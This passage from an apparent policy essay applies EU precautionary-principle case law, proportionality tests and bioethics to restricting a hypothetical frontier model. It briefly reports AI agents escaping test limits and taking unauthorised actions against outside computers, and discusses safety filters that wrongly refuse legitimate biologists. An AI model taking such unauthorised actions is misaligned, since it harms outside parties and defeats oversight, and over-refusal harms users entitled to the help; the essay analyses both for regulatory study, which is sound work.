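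EU law deals with this partly by requiring a precautionary measure to be proportional to the level of protection that the authority has chosen (European Commission, *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*, 2000). An authority can choose this level without knowing any probabilities. For example, it might decide that no model on the market should enable an untrained person to shut down a hospital's network. It then asks which measures would achieve this and which of them is the least burdensome.

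This looks circular, because an authority that wants a harsh measure could justify it by choosing a very high level of protection. The Commission limits that freedom by ruling out zero risk as a goal and adding several other conditions.

### The conditions of 2000

The Communication is non-binding guidance. It covers the environment and human, animal and plant health, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but its conditions are general enough to transfer.

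Experts should first carry out as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. They identify the hazard, describe how severe its effects could be, estimate how many people it could reach, and combine these into an overall judgement, stating the uncertainty at each stage. For H3, they would ask what kinds of software flaw it can find, what an attacker could do with them, and how many potential attackers would have access. The authority should take a minority view seriously if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable.

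Politicians then decide whether to act. They may do nothing, fund research or warn the public. If they restrict a product, the measure has to meet six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure fits the chosen level of protection and doesn't aim at zero risk | Vetting users instead of banning a model, if this protects people equally well |
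| Non-discrimination | The authority treats comparable cases alike | The same rule for American, Chinese and French models with the same abilities |
| Consistency | The measure resembles those in similar areas where the science is complete | No total ban on a suspected hacking aid if proven ones need only a licence |
| Costs and benefits | The authority compares acting with not acting, in the short and long term | Counting the software flaws that defenders won't find without the model |
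| Review | The authority re-examines the measure as knowledge improves | Lifting a restriction after better tests |
| Responsibility for evidence | The measure can assign the research to somebody | Requiring the developer to pay for those tests |

The comparison of costs and benefits includes what the public is willing to accept as well as economic effects. The Commission, following the courts, also gives health more weight than economic interests. A company therefore can't defeat a measure merely by showing that it loses more money than the measure saves.

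The Commission also warns that experts who make a worst-case assumption at every stage will exaggerate the risk. Suppose Halden's staff double their best estimates of H3's ability, the number of attackers, and the damage per attack. Because these factors multiply, their final figure is eight times their best estimate of the risk. The Commission thinks this can be prudent, because it gives some assurance against underestimating the danger. But someone who then adds a safety margin should know that the figure already contains one.

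The review condition doesn't set a deadline, so a measure may stay in force as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk is still too high for society to accept. *Approaches to Precaution* (2020), by the campaign group ClientEarth, contrasts this EU approach with World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health, which make precautionary measures provisional and require governments to review them within a reasonable time. ClientEarth prefers the EU's approach because some uncertainty never goes away. The difference may be smaller than ClientEarth suggests, since the Commission reads the trade rules as also tying a measure's duration to scientific progress. Either way, a fixed review date seems better for AI, because developers produce new evidence every few months and a restriction left unreviewed for two years could outlast the model's commercial life.

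### Antibiotics in animal feed

In December 1998 the EU's Council banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed in low doses to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would pass to people, but nobody had proved the link. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four, challenged the ban in court. It claimed that the EU institutions had pursued "zero risk" for political reasons instead of assessing the danger properly.

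The EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) ruled on the case, *Pfizer Animal Health*, in September 2002. It largely confirmed the principles in the Communication, according to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The court agreed with Pfizer that authorities can't base a preventive measure on scientifically unverified "mere conjecture". There must be some probability of harm, and authorities can't insist on zero risk.

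Pfizer lost its challenge to the EU's ban on virginiamycin even though the EU's own scientific committee had sided with it. The committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had banned the drug earlier, and wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people before a full assessment. Olivier Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle: New Developments in the Case Law of the Court of First Instance*, explains that the Council could still go ahead because scientists have an advisory role, while politicians answer to the public for the level of risk that society accepts. A political body that departs from scientific advice must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The Council had other studies to rely on, including one on live rats, and the court noted that resistance is virtually irreversible.

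Precautionary duties therefore require some evidence of risk, but fairly little. A regulator that restricted H3 because a novelist had imagined a similar model taking over a power grid would be relying on conjecture. Halden's finding that H3 took over 17 of 100 simulated networks is evidence of a risk, even though no criminal has used H3 yet. Claims about human extinction are harder to classify. The attacks of 2026 show that agents can escape their limits, so some loss of control is more than a hypothesis, but the attacks don't show how far it could go.

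In a parallel case, the manufacturer Alpharma complained that the committee hadn't examined its antibiotic at all before the ban. The court accepted that the Council could reason from other antibiotics of the same class. A regulator might similarly want to restrict a new AI model because others of its generation had attacked outside computers. The reasoning would be weaker than for antibiotics, because similar models can behave quite differently. In the British tests of July 2026, one of the seven models took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

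### Two judgments about bees

In 2013 the Commission restricted four insecticides to protect bees. Three were neonicotinoids, made by Bayer and Syngenta, and the fourth was fipronil, made by BASF. All three companies sued. On 17 May 2018 the General Court upheld the restrictions on the neonicotinoids but annulled most of the measure on fipronil (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, 2018).

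In the neonicotinoid case, everyone accepted that losing enough individual bees endangers a colony, but they disagreed about how many is enough. The Commission thought that losses above 3.5 per cent were no longer negligible, Bayer mentioned 7 per cent, and Syngenta cited a study by its own employees that put the figure above 20 per cent. The court held that the Commission could act before anyone had settled this. It also found the restrictions proportionate, because they still allowed use in greenhouses and some spraying after flowering, and because in this field the court annuls a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Bayer appealed and lost in 2021.

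In *BASF Agro*, the court ruled that the Commission had breached the precautionary principle by restricting fipronil without comparing the consequences of doing so with the consequences of not acting. On this view, a regulator that ignores the drawbacks of its own caution is misapplying the principle rather than being too precautionary.

BASF won because the Commission hadn't made a proper comparison. The court didn't find that fipronil was safe or that the restrictions were too heavy, and the Commission might have reached the same result if it had made one. The ban on selling treated seeds also survived, because BASF didn't sell any and so couldn't challenge it. Both judgments imply that an AI developer has a much better chance of overturning a restriction when the regulator skipped a required step than when it completed every step and chose a strict measure.

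### How much risk may remain?

No set of safeguards removes every risk, so a regulator has to decide when a developer has done enough. Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, the residual risk of a high-risk system such as hiring software must be "judged to be acceptable". In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets this using a test from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test sorts risks into three bands. Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, and Teichmann includes the Act's banned practices, such as social scoring, in this band. Others, such as those of a spam filter, are so small that they require little action. For risks in between, a company must keep reducing the risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

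Teichmann adds that the acceptable level should fall over time. The Act refers to the "state of the art", so a bias that no known method can remove may be acceptable today, but not once other developers have learned to remove it. This is a sensible way to keep a law up to date, though it makes it harder for a company to predict how long its safeguards will be good enough.

Teichmann's reading isn't the only possible one. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", and a safeguard can be feasible but ruinously expensive. Teichmann takes cost into account by relying on the Act's recitals, which call for measures that are proportionate as well as effective. He is also writing about high-risk systems, whereas frontier models fall under Article 55 and the Code of Practice. But the Code also calls on developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and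 it doesn't specify how much they must spend either.

### Reasonable practicability in numbers

Suppose a new safeguard would cost Halden €20 million and cut the chance of a €1 billion harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected gain is 1 per cent of €1 billion, or €10 million. If the duty covers only safeguards that cost no more than the expected gain, Halden doesn't have to install this one. If the duty applies unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate", and that means more than three times the gain, Halden may have to spend up to €30 million, so it would have to install the safeguard.

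There is no official factor of three for AI, but in British nuclear safety the Health and Safety Executive has started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and up to 10 for high risks to the public. One reason for a factor above 1 is that the company pays for the safeguard while other people suffer the harm, so a factor of 1 would let it endanger them whenever that was slightly cheaper. Critics can object that spending €20 million to gain €10 million is wasteful. They are right if Halden would otherwise spend the money on a safeguard that prevents more harm, but the objection is weaker if the money would go to a larger dividend.

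Now suppose nobody knows how well the safeguard works. Experts say only that it would reduce the chance of harm by somewhere between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. (For the higher figure to be possible, the original chance must be at least 3 per cent, so that is uncertain too.)

| Reduction in percentage points | Expected gain | Even balance | Up to three times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €1 million | Fails | Fails |
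| 0.67 | €6.7 million | Fails | Just passes |
| 1 | €10 million | Fails | Passes |
| 2 | €20 million | Just passes | Passes |
| 3 | €30 million | Passes | Passes |

Neither version of the test gives a definite answer over the whole range. One response is to take an average. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average reduction is 1.55 points and the expected gain is €15.5 million. If small reductions are more likely, so that each doubling has the same probability, the average is about 0.85 points and the expected gain is about €8.5 million. With either average, the safeguard fails the even balance and passes the threefold test.

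Another response is to let the burden of proof decide. If Halden had to prove, as a British employer does, that it couldn't reasonably have done more, it would have to show that the reduction is below 0.67 points. It couldn't show that with this evidence, so it would have to install the safeguard. If the regulator instead had to show that the reduction is above 0.67 points, it would fail for the same reason. Halden may also be able to run a trial. If a trial costs €1 million and might show that a €20 million safeguard is nearly useless, it is probably worth paying for.

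The test works less well for catastrophes. If the possible harm is €1 trillion, the safeguard passes the even balance by reducing the chance of that harm by just one in 50,000. No experiment could detect such a small reduction, so anyone who wanted the safeguard could claim that it achieves one. The calculation then permits nearly everything, and any limits have to come from the other requirements. The rule in *Pfizer* excludes dangers without any evidence, and the necessity step still requires the regulator to choose the least burdensome of equally effective measures.

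### Three duties on developers

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the Code's procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of their severity and probability. In recital (c) of the Code, signatories accept that the level of scrutiny, especially the level of detail in documents, should match the risk, and that they needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

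Suppose the Commission is considering three duties for Halden, with the invented burdens below. The table shows how much each duty must reduce the chance of harm if its cost may be up to three times the gain.

| Duty | Burden on Halden and its customers | Reduction needed for a €1 billion harm | Reduction needed for a €100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | €1 million | 0.03 points | 0.0003 points |
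| Outside evaluation before release | €10 million | 0.33 points | 0.0033 points |
| Six-month halt to release | €300 million | 10 points | 0.1 points |

Documentation duties pass the proportionality test most easily. Documentation doesn't make a model safer by itself, but a regulator needs to see how Halden reached its decision to correct a bad one. The regulator needs little evidence of danger to ask for records, since the burden is small and the records supply evidence for later decisions. The duty must still be necessary, so if Halden already has a suitable report for California, the Commission has no good reason to demand the same facts in another format.

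Outside evaluation is more contestable, because it usually causes delay. Halden's own tests are a milder alternative, but probably not an equally effective one, since Halden wants to release the model and outsiders don't care whether it does. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards when they reviewed them, which supports this a little. But the duty is only suitable if the evaluators are competent and get access quickly. The Code allows for this by requiring outside evaluators for each systemic risk unless the model is about as safe as one that has already qualified as a safe reference, or the signatory searched early and found nobody suitable. A signatory that found nobody must count the missing evaluation as a further source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

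Halting a release requires by far the strongest justification. A halt may be unsuitable if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, because keeping H3 off the market would then achieve little. It is unnecessary if a filter or a list of vetted users would protect people equally well. For instance, if Halden planned to publish H3's weights, the Commission could forbid only that and let Halden sell access over the internet. After *BASF Agro*, the Commission would also have to consider the consequences of keeping H3 off the market, including flaws in hospital software that would go unfound.

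A halt can still be proportionate. The Communication accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. If Halden's filter stops 94 per cent of attacks, the safety target is 98 per cent and no other safeguard is ready, a halt until the filter meets the target is proportionate. It has a clear end, and Halden can shorten it by working faster. A halt "until AI is safe" would be much harder to defend, because nobody could say what evidence would justify lifting it.

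The Act roughly follows this ranking. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model only where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may ask for new safeguards after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. This wording resembles the standard in *Pfizer*, since a concern can be substantiated without proof that harm will follow.

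### Small firms and similar models

A fixed compliance cost is a much heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. A cost of €2 million a year is 0.05 per cent of Halden's €4 billion turnover, but 5 per cent for a company with a turnover of €40 million. The Act's recitals therefore call for simpler ways of complying for small and medium-sized firms, and Article 56 requires reporting commitments to reflect a participant's size and capacity. The Code extends this to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps. It may exempt them from some reporting, and the AI Office may help them arrange outside evaluations.

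Helping small firms with safety evaluations is better than exempting them. A dangerous model does the same damage whether its developer employs 100 people or 10,000, so an exemption leaves the public less protected. If the AI Office pays for part of the evaluation, it reduces the firm's burden without weakening that protection.

The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized company also fits AI badly. It covers companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. An independent laboratory with 200 researchers, billions in investment and hardly any sales could qualify, even though it can easily afford the tests. For frontier models, spending on computing power would be a better measure of what a company can afford.

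The shorter route for models similar to a safe reference model is easier to justify, because eligibility depends on how dangerous the model is rather than on who developed it. If a smaller version of H3 qualifies, a full evaluation of it would cost nearly as much as the evaluation of H3 and reveal much less.

### Are the duties too heavy?

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation. In 2021 the Center estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and would cost a medium-sized firm that uses one high-risk system up to €400,000. It took its basic figures from a study for the Commission, and the study's researchers objected that the Center had misused them. The study's highest estimates were for companies that had none of the required procedures in place,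 and most of the AI market would not count as high-risk.

Neither side was writing about frontier models, since the 2021 proposal had no rules for them. The figures are therefore relevant to a hospital supplier but much less so to OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's statement that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored is a better indication for frontier developers. This is a serious expense, but OpenAI itself chose that level of monitoring after its agents had attacked another company.

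Businesses that complained about the burden got some relief in July 2026, when the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay was largely because the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to comply without detailed instructions. That is a fair objection on proportionality grounds, but it supports waiting for the standards more than it supports weakening the duties. The Omnibus didn't postpone the duties for models with systemic risk.

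### Are they too light?

Other critics think the duties are too light, and for frontier models they have the better evidence. The attacks of July 2026 showed that the danger was more than conjecture, which removes one of the main objections to stricter rules on containment. The attacks don't prove that the duties in Article 55 are inadequate. Those duties had applied for almost a year, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them, and it is disputed whether they covered the tests in question.

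The Code also lets each company propose how much risk is acceptable. Under the Communication of 2000, that choice is political. Proportionality compares a measure with the chosen level of protection, so if a company chooses a low level, modest safeguards are proportionate. The AI Office can reject the company's criteria, but it then needs its own view of the right level, and the EU hasn't published one for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

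Penalties may also be too small. The largest fine for Halden is €120 million, or 3 per cent of its turnover. Suppose it could save €20 million by leaving out a legally required safeguard, and the chance that the Commission notices and imposes the full fine is one in ten. The expected fine is €12 million, so a company that cared only about money would leave the safeguard out. The Commission could change this without adding any new duty by checking often enough to raise the chance above one in six.

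## What does the duty not to harm require of developers and regulators?

Most people would say that Halden has a moral duty not to endanger hospitals, even if nobody could fine it for doing so. Philosophers call the duty not to harm others non-maleficence. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made it one of four principles in their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), alongside beneficence (the duty to do good), justice and respect for autonomy.

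Doctors long ago paired two of these principles, beneficence (helping) and non-maleficence (not harming). The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* quotes Hippocrates, who told physicians "to help and do no harm". Halden can avoid poisoning anyone, but it can't help everyone, so it has some choice about whom to help and how much. Beauchamp and Childress also think non-maleficence is usually a good basis for legal penalties and beneficence usually isn't. A state may punish a company for selling a dangerous medicine, but rarely for failing to invent a good one. Neither principle is absolute, since a surgeon has to cut a patient open to help.

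### Due care

Non-maleficence also forbids carelessly exposing people to risk, so a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still done wrong. The standard is due care, which Queensborough Community College's *The Moral Climate of Health Care* describes as keeping risks to an acceptable level rather than removing them all.

Due care is also the right standard for harm that nobody foresaw. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a heavy transport, although it has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. The bridge holds. If only the outcome mattered, she acted rightly, which hardly anyone believes. A rule that judges decisions only afterwards also can't help anyone to make them. The reverse holds for a careful developer. If Halden tests H3 thoroughly and H3 then injures someone in a way that no competent developer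 could have anticipated, Halden hasn't failed in its duty. (The law of negligence takes a similar view.)

A developer can't show due care merely by pointing out that no study has found any harm. In Hansson's example, a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10 to 10.5 per cent, and researchers can't distinguish the five extra cases from chance. By his rule of thumb, a study of people reliably detects an increase only if it is at least a tenth of the existing rate. A product could therefore kill one user in 100 through a disease that already kills one person in ten without anyone noticing, although people commonly want lethal risks to be below one in 100,000 or one in a million. The harm from a chatbot that slightly worsened a common illness such as depression would be similarly hard to detect.

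### From medicine to AI ethics

In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adapted the medical principles in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions). Under "prevention of harm", AI systems should neither cause nor worsen harm, and developers should pay special attention to vulnerable people and to unequal relationships, such as those between employers and employees. A draft from December 2018 also included a principle of doing good, which the group dropped from the final list. AI ethics can't rest on "prevention of harm" alone, because a company could fully satisfy that principle by building nothing.

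UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Its principle of "Proportionality and Do No Harm" makes several demands:

- Nobody should do more with AI than a legitimate aim requires.
- If harm is possible, there should be a risk assessment and measures to prevent the harm.
- People who choose to use AI must justify both that choice and the method. The method must suit the aim, respect human rights and have a rigorous scientific basis.
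- A human should make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death.
- Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

The duty to assess and prevent harm in UNESCO's Recommendation applies whenever "any harm" is possible, without a threshold for severity or evidence. Read literally, this covers every model. UNESCO softens the duty by accepting that its principles can conflict and that people must then weigh them in context. The Recommendation isn't binding, but it is usefully broader than the AI Act because it applies from the research stage onwards, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a model in the laboratory.

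### Harm that a developer foresees

Halden may foresee a harm clearly and still want to go ahead. Suppose H3 would help medical researchers find treatments that save 5,000 lives, while attackers who got past its safeguards would cause 100 deaths. Under the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, it matters that Halden doesn't want these deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four traditional conditions for causing a harm that one foresees. Here they are applied to H3:

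1. The act must be good or neutral in itself. Releasing a useful piece of software is.
2. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. Halden wants the treatments and would be relieved if every attack failed.
3. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The treatments don't come from the attacks. Halden would break this condition if it let criminals attack a few hospitals in order to frighten the others into improving their security.
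4. There must be a sufficiently serious reason for accepting the harm. Saving 5,000 lives is such a reason if 100 deaths are unavoidable.

The doctrine excuses only some unintended harms, though people often misread it as excusing them all. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a possibly lethal dose of opiates, even if she only wants to relieve the pain. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people must minimise the harm they foresee, even if this means accepting more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit. If a filter would prevent 90 of the 100 deaths but slow the research enough to lose 50 of the 5,000 lives, Halden should install it. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* similarly asks scientists to consider whether a less risky approach would bring similar benefits.

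A good end sometimes requires less harm than people assume. Philosophers often illustrate double effect with a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing that it will shorten the patient's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specialists agree that the right doses hardly ever shorten life, and the belief that they do may have led doctors to give too little pain relief. A developer that calls attacks an unavoidable consequence of medical progress should likewise check whether that is true. It might be able to offer the most dangerous functions only to established laboratories.

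A release also differs from the standard cases because the harm is possible rather than nearly certain, and somebody else would commit it. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, reports that the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke found the same two differences in research that others may misuse. Uniacke still holds scientists responsible for harm they foresee and enable, so they must keep the risk as low as they can. The same should apply to Halden, which knows that attackers need H3 to do this damage.

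### Objections to double effect

One objection is that people can't reliably tell a means from a side effect. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people one of two stories about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped intentionally. His attitude was the same in both stories, so people's disapproval seems to have affected what they counted as intended. Halden's critics might therefore call the attacks part of its plan while its supporters call them a side effect, and the doctrine would do little to settle the argument.

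T. M. Scanlon objects that intentions don't make an action permissible or impermissible in the way the doctrine claims, although they show whether someone reasoned well. Suppose two developers release identical models with identical safeguards, and one secretly hopes that attackers will ruin a competitor. That developer deserves more blame, but it would be strange for a regulator to forbid only its release when both pose the same danger to the public. Scanlon's objection is convincing for regulation, because officials can test safeguards but not motives, and they protect the public most by requiring developers to minimise harm and to have a good enough reason for any that remains. Intentions are still useful evidence of what a company will do next, because one that welcomes attacks is unlikely to fix its safeguards.

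### Risks that people haven't agreed to

The people whom H3 might endanger haven't agreed to the risk, and many have never heard of Halden. Hansson argues that even if they have a right not to be killed, a right not to be exposed to any risk of death would make society impossible. Every driver slightly raises that risk for everyone else in town. Requiring actual consent would have the same problem, because each resident could veto everyone else's car and coal fire.

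Robert Nozick objected to ignoring risks below a certain probability. He argued that defenders of strict rights don't permit the theft of a penny just because a penny is small, so they have no principled reason to permit a small probability of harm. A limit on each person's risk is also a poor guide to systemic harm. If each of eight billion people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, this could mean about 8,000 scattered deaths or a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the possible extinction much worse, even though each person's risk is the same in both cases.

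Adding up the expected deaths doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. The managers can send in a repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a one in 1,000 risk of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send the repairman and 10 if they release the gas. Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

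His own solution is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person. Traffic roughly qualifies, since most people endangered by cars also depend on road transport. AI is a harder case because a farmer without internet access would share the risk of an engineered pandemic with Halden's shareholders but might receive few of AI's benefits.

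*Gain-of-Function Research* suggests a softer criterion, under which imposing a risk is acceptable to the degree that the system is fair and benefits the people exposed. A stricter criterion could let a little unfairness rule out a technology that greatly helped nearly everyone. Halden could then improve its case by offering medical tools cheaply in poor countries or by paying into a compensation fund. Compensation is most promising for the kind of activities that *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines, which are routine and risky but socially useful. It can't do much to justify a risk of human extinction, because there would be nobody left to compensate.

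### Prospects or outcomes?

Contractualists such as Scanlon ask whether anybody could reasonably reject the principle that permits a risk. They disagree about whether to judge the principle by each person's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens. Suppose H3 saves each of ten million people several hours of paperwork but gives each of them a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. Everyone could accept this on the basis of their prospects, since people run greater risks to visit a shop. But about one person will die, and if outcomes are what matter, that person's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about paperwork.

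Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds problems with both views. Judging by outcomes gives implausible answers in some cases where an activity benefits many people and harms a few. Judging by prospects can permit objectionable rules. For example, it might allow a lottery that selects a few people for fatal medical experiments, as long as the resulting cures improved everyone's prospects before the draw. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live with.

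*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* focuses more on outcomes but gives priority to people who definitely exist. A policy that will certainly kill one person and a policy that exposes 1,000 people to independent risks of one in 1,000 each have one expected death, but the second has about a 37 per cent chance of killing nobody. Because the second policy may have no victim, a victim's objection to it counts for less on this view. Applied to an unlikely catastrophe, this reasoning could discount the complaints of millions of possible victims, which seems wrong. Suikkanen's proposal handles this case better, because everyone who lives under the threat of a catastrophe definitely exists.

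### Safeguards can harm people too

The duty not to harm applies equally to people who design safeguards. If a filter blocks a doctor's question about a rare infection, her patient may suffer.

Measured rates of refusal are low on average. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an improved version of its classifiers had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of real traffic. In January 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for a newer version. These are the company's own figures, and some of the refusals were presumably correct. A low average could also hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose users have a million conversations with H3, and biologists account for 5,000 of them. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, H3 would refuse 500 conversations, and if these were all with biologists, a tenth of the biologists' conversations would be refused. Developers should therefore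 publish separate figures for the professions that their filters affect most.

The Code of Practice recognises this problem in recital (f). Samwald and colleagues want developers to work on targeted methods that reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledge that these take more technical effort than a blunt filter. Anthropic's lower figure suggests that the effort can work. But the recital sets no maximum rate of wrongful refusal, so a developer that blocks too much risks little under it.

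Security tools present a similar difficulty. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), computer security experts overwhelmingly support research on tools that criminals can also use, because the same functions protect dissidents, journalists and victims of abuse. A model that refuses to explain how to hide a phone's location may hinder a stalker, but it may also keep his victim from learning how to hide from him.

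Monitoring can invade privacy, which UNESCO wants everyone to protect throughout an AI system's life. Suppose H3 has 50 million conversations a day and 50 of them involve a serious attack. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other conversations will flag 45 attacks and about 50,000 innocent conversations. If staff read everything it flags, more than 99.9 per cent of what they read will be innocent, and some of it will be about illness or divorce. Halden could reduce the intrusion by having a second, more accurate detector check the flagged conversations first, and by deleting the false alarms.

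Delaying a model's release can lead to deaths. If H3 would lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 people a year, and releasing H3 six weeks late delayed the treatment by the same amount, about 115 more people would die. The real figure might be much lower, because a new drug still needs years of trials, and researchers could use an older model in the meantime. But being unable to name the victims doesn't make the figure zero. They resemble the five extra cancer patients in Hansson's example, whom no study would detect. A regulator is much more likely to face an angry family after an attack than after a delay, so even a well-meaning regulator has a reason to be too cautious.

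Public health ethics offers some guidance, because quarantine also restricts innocent people to protect others. *Gain-of-Function Research* collects principles that include making the restriction as light as possible, compensating the people it affects and letting them appeal. A biologist whose account Halden blocks should be able to reach a person who can unblock it within a day or so. If she has to prove her credentials, Halden should pay for the check.

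### Is doing harm worse than failing to help?

Many people who favour precaution give more weight to the deaths that a new technology might cause than to those it might prevent. *Gain-of-Function Research* illustrates the effect of this weighting with an invented case. Without a certain experiment on bird flu, natural pandemics would kill 10 million people on average. The experiment would lead to better countermeasures that reduce that figure to 7 million, but accidents and misuse of the research would kill another 2.66 million. It would therefore save 340,000 lives on average, yet anyone who thinks that causing or enabling a death is at least 13 per cent worse than failing to prevent one should reject it.

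Ordinary moral judgement supports some difference between doing harm and allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to rescue five people. He may drive past one other person who needs rescuing, but he may not run over someone trapped on the road. James Rachels argued against the difference with two men who each want to inherit a young cousin's money. One drowns the boy in the bath, while the other finds him drowning and watches. They seem equally wicked, so Rachels concluded that killing isn't in itself worse than letting die. His example shows that the difference doesn't always matter, but it gives no reason to reject the judgement about Foot's driver.

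The argument for extra caution by developers is strongest for AI escapes and weaker for misuse. If Halden's agents break out of a test and attack a clinic, no other person has chosen the attack, so Halden comes close to doing the harm itself. If a criminal misuses H3, Halden has enabled the harm, which is usually less serious than doing it. If Halden keeps H3 to itself, it has only failed to help.

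For regulators, the argument may work in the opposite direction, because a regulator that restricts a product is itself acting, as Steel pointed out. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done more than fail to help, whereas a regulator that permits H3 merely fails to prevent harm by others. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, regulators should apparently hesitate to restrict anything. The best reply is that a lifeguard has no right to drive over sunbathers to reach the swimmer, so a bystander may stop her. Similarly, a regulator may block H3 if Halden has no right to impose the risk on everyone else. But whether Halden has that right depends on how large the risk is and how fairly people share the risks and benefits, and we can't determine either from the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

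People can favour precaution against the worst disasters without distinguishing between causing harm and failing to prevent it. *Gain-of-Function Research* describes a bet on one roll of a die, in which a player loses $100,000 on a six and wins $20,001 on any other number. The bet is worth 83 cents on average, but almost nobody without a fortune would take it. In the bird flu case, the experiment carries a 0.06 per cent chance of killing 2.5 billion people. Someone who thinks all deaths are equally bad, whatever their cause, could still refuse to take that risk to save 340,000 lives on average.

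This reasoning doesn't extend to everyday safeguards. Suppose no catastrophe is at stake, and a filter on H3 prevents 90 deaths from attacks but slows medical research that would have prevented 150 deaths. Halden should leave the filter out unless enabling a death is more than about 1.7 times as bad as failing to prevent one. A difference that large is hard to defend when criminals, rather than Halden, commit the attacks.
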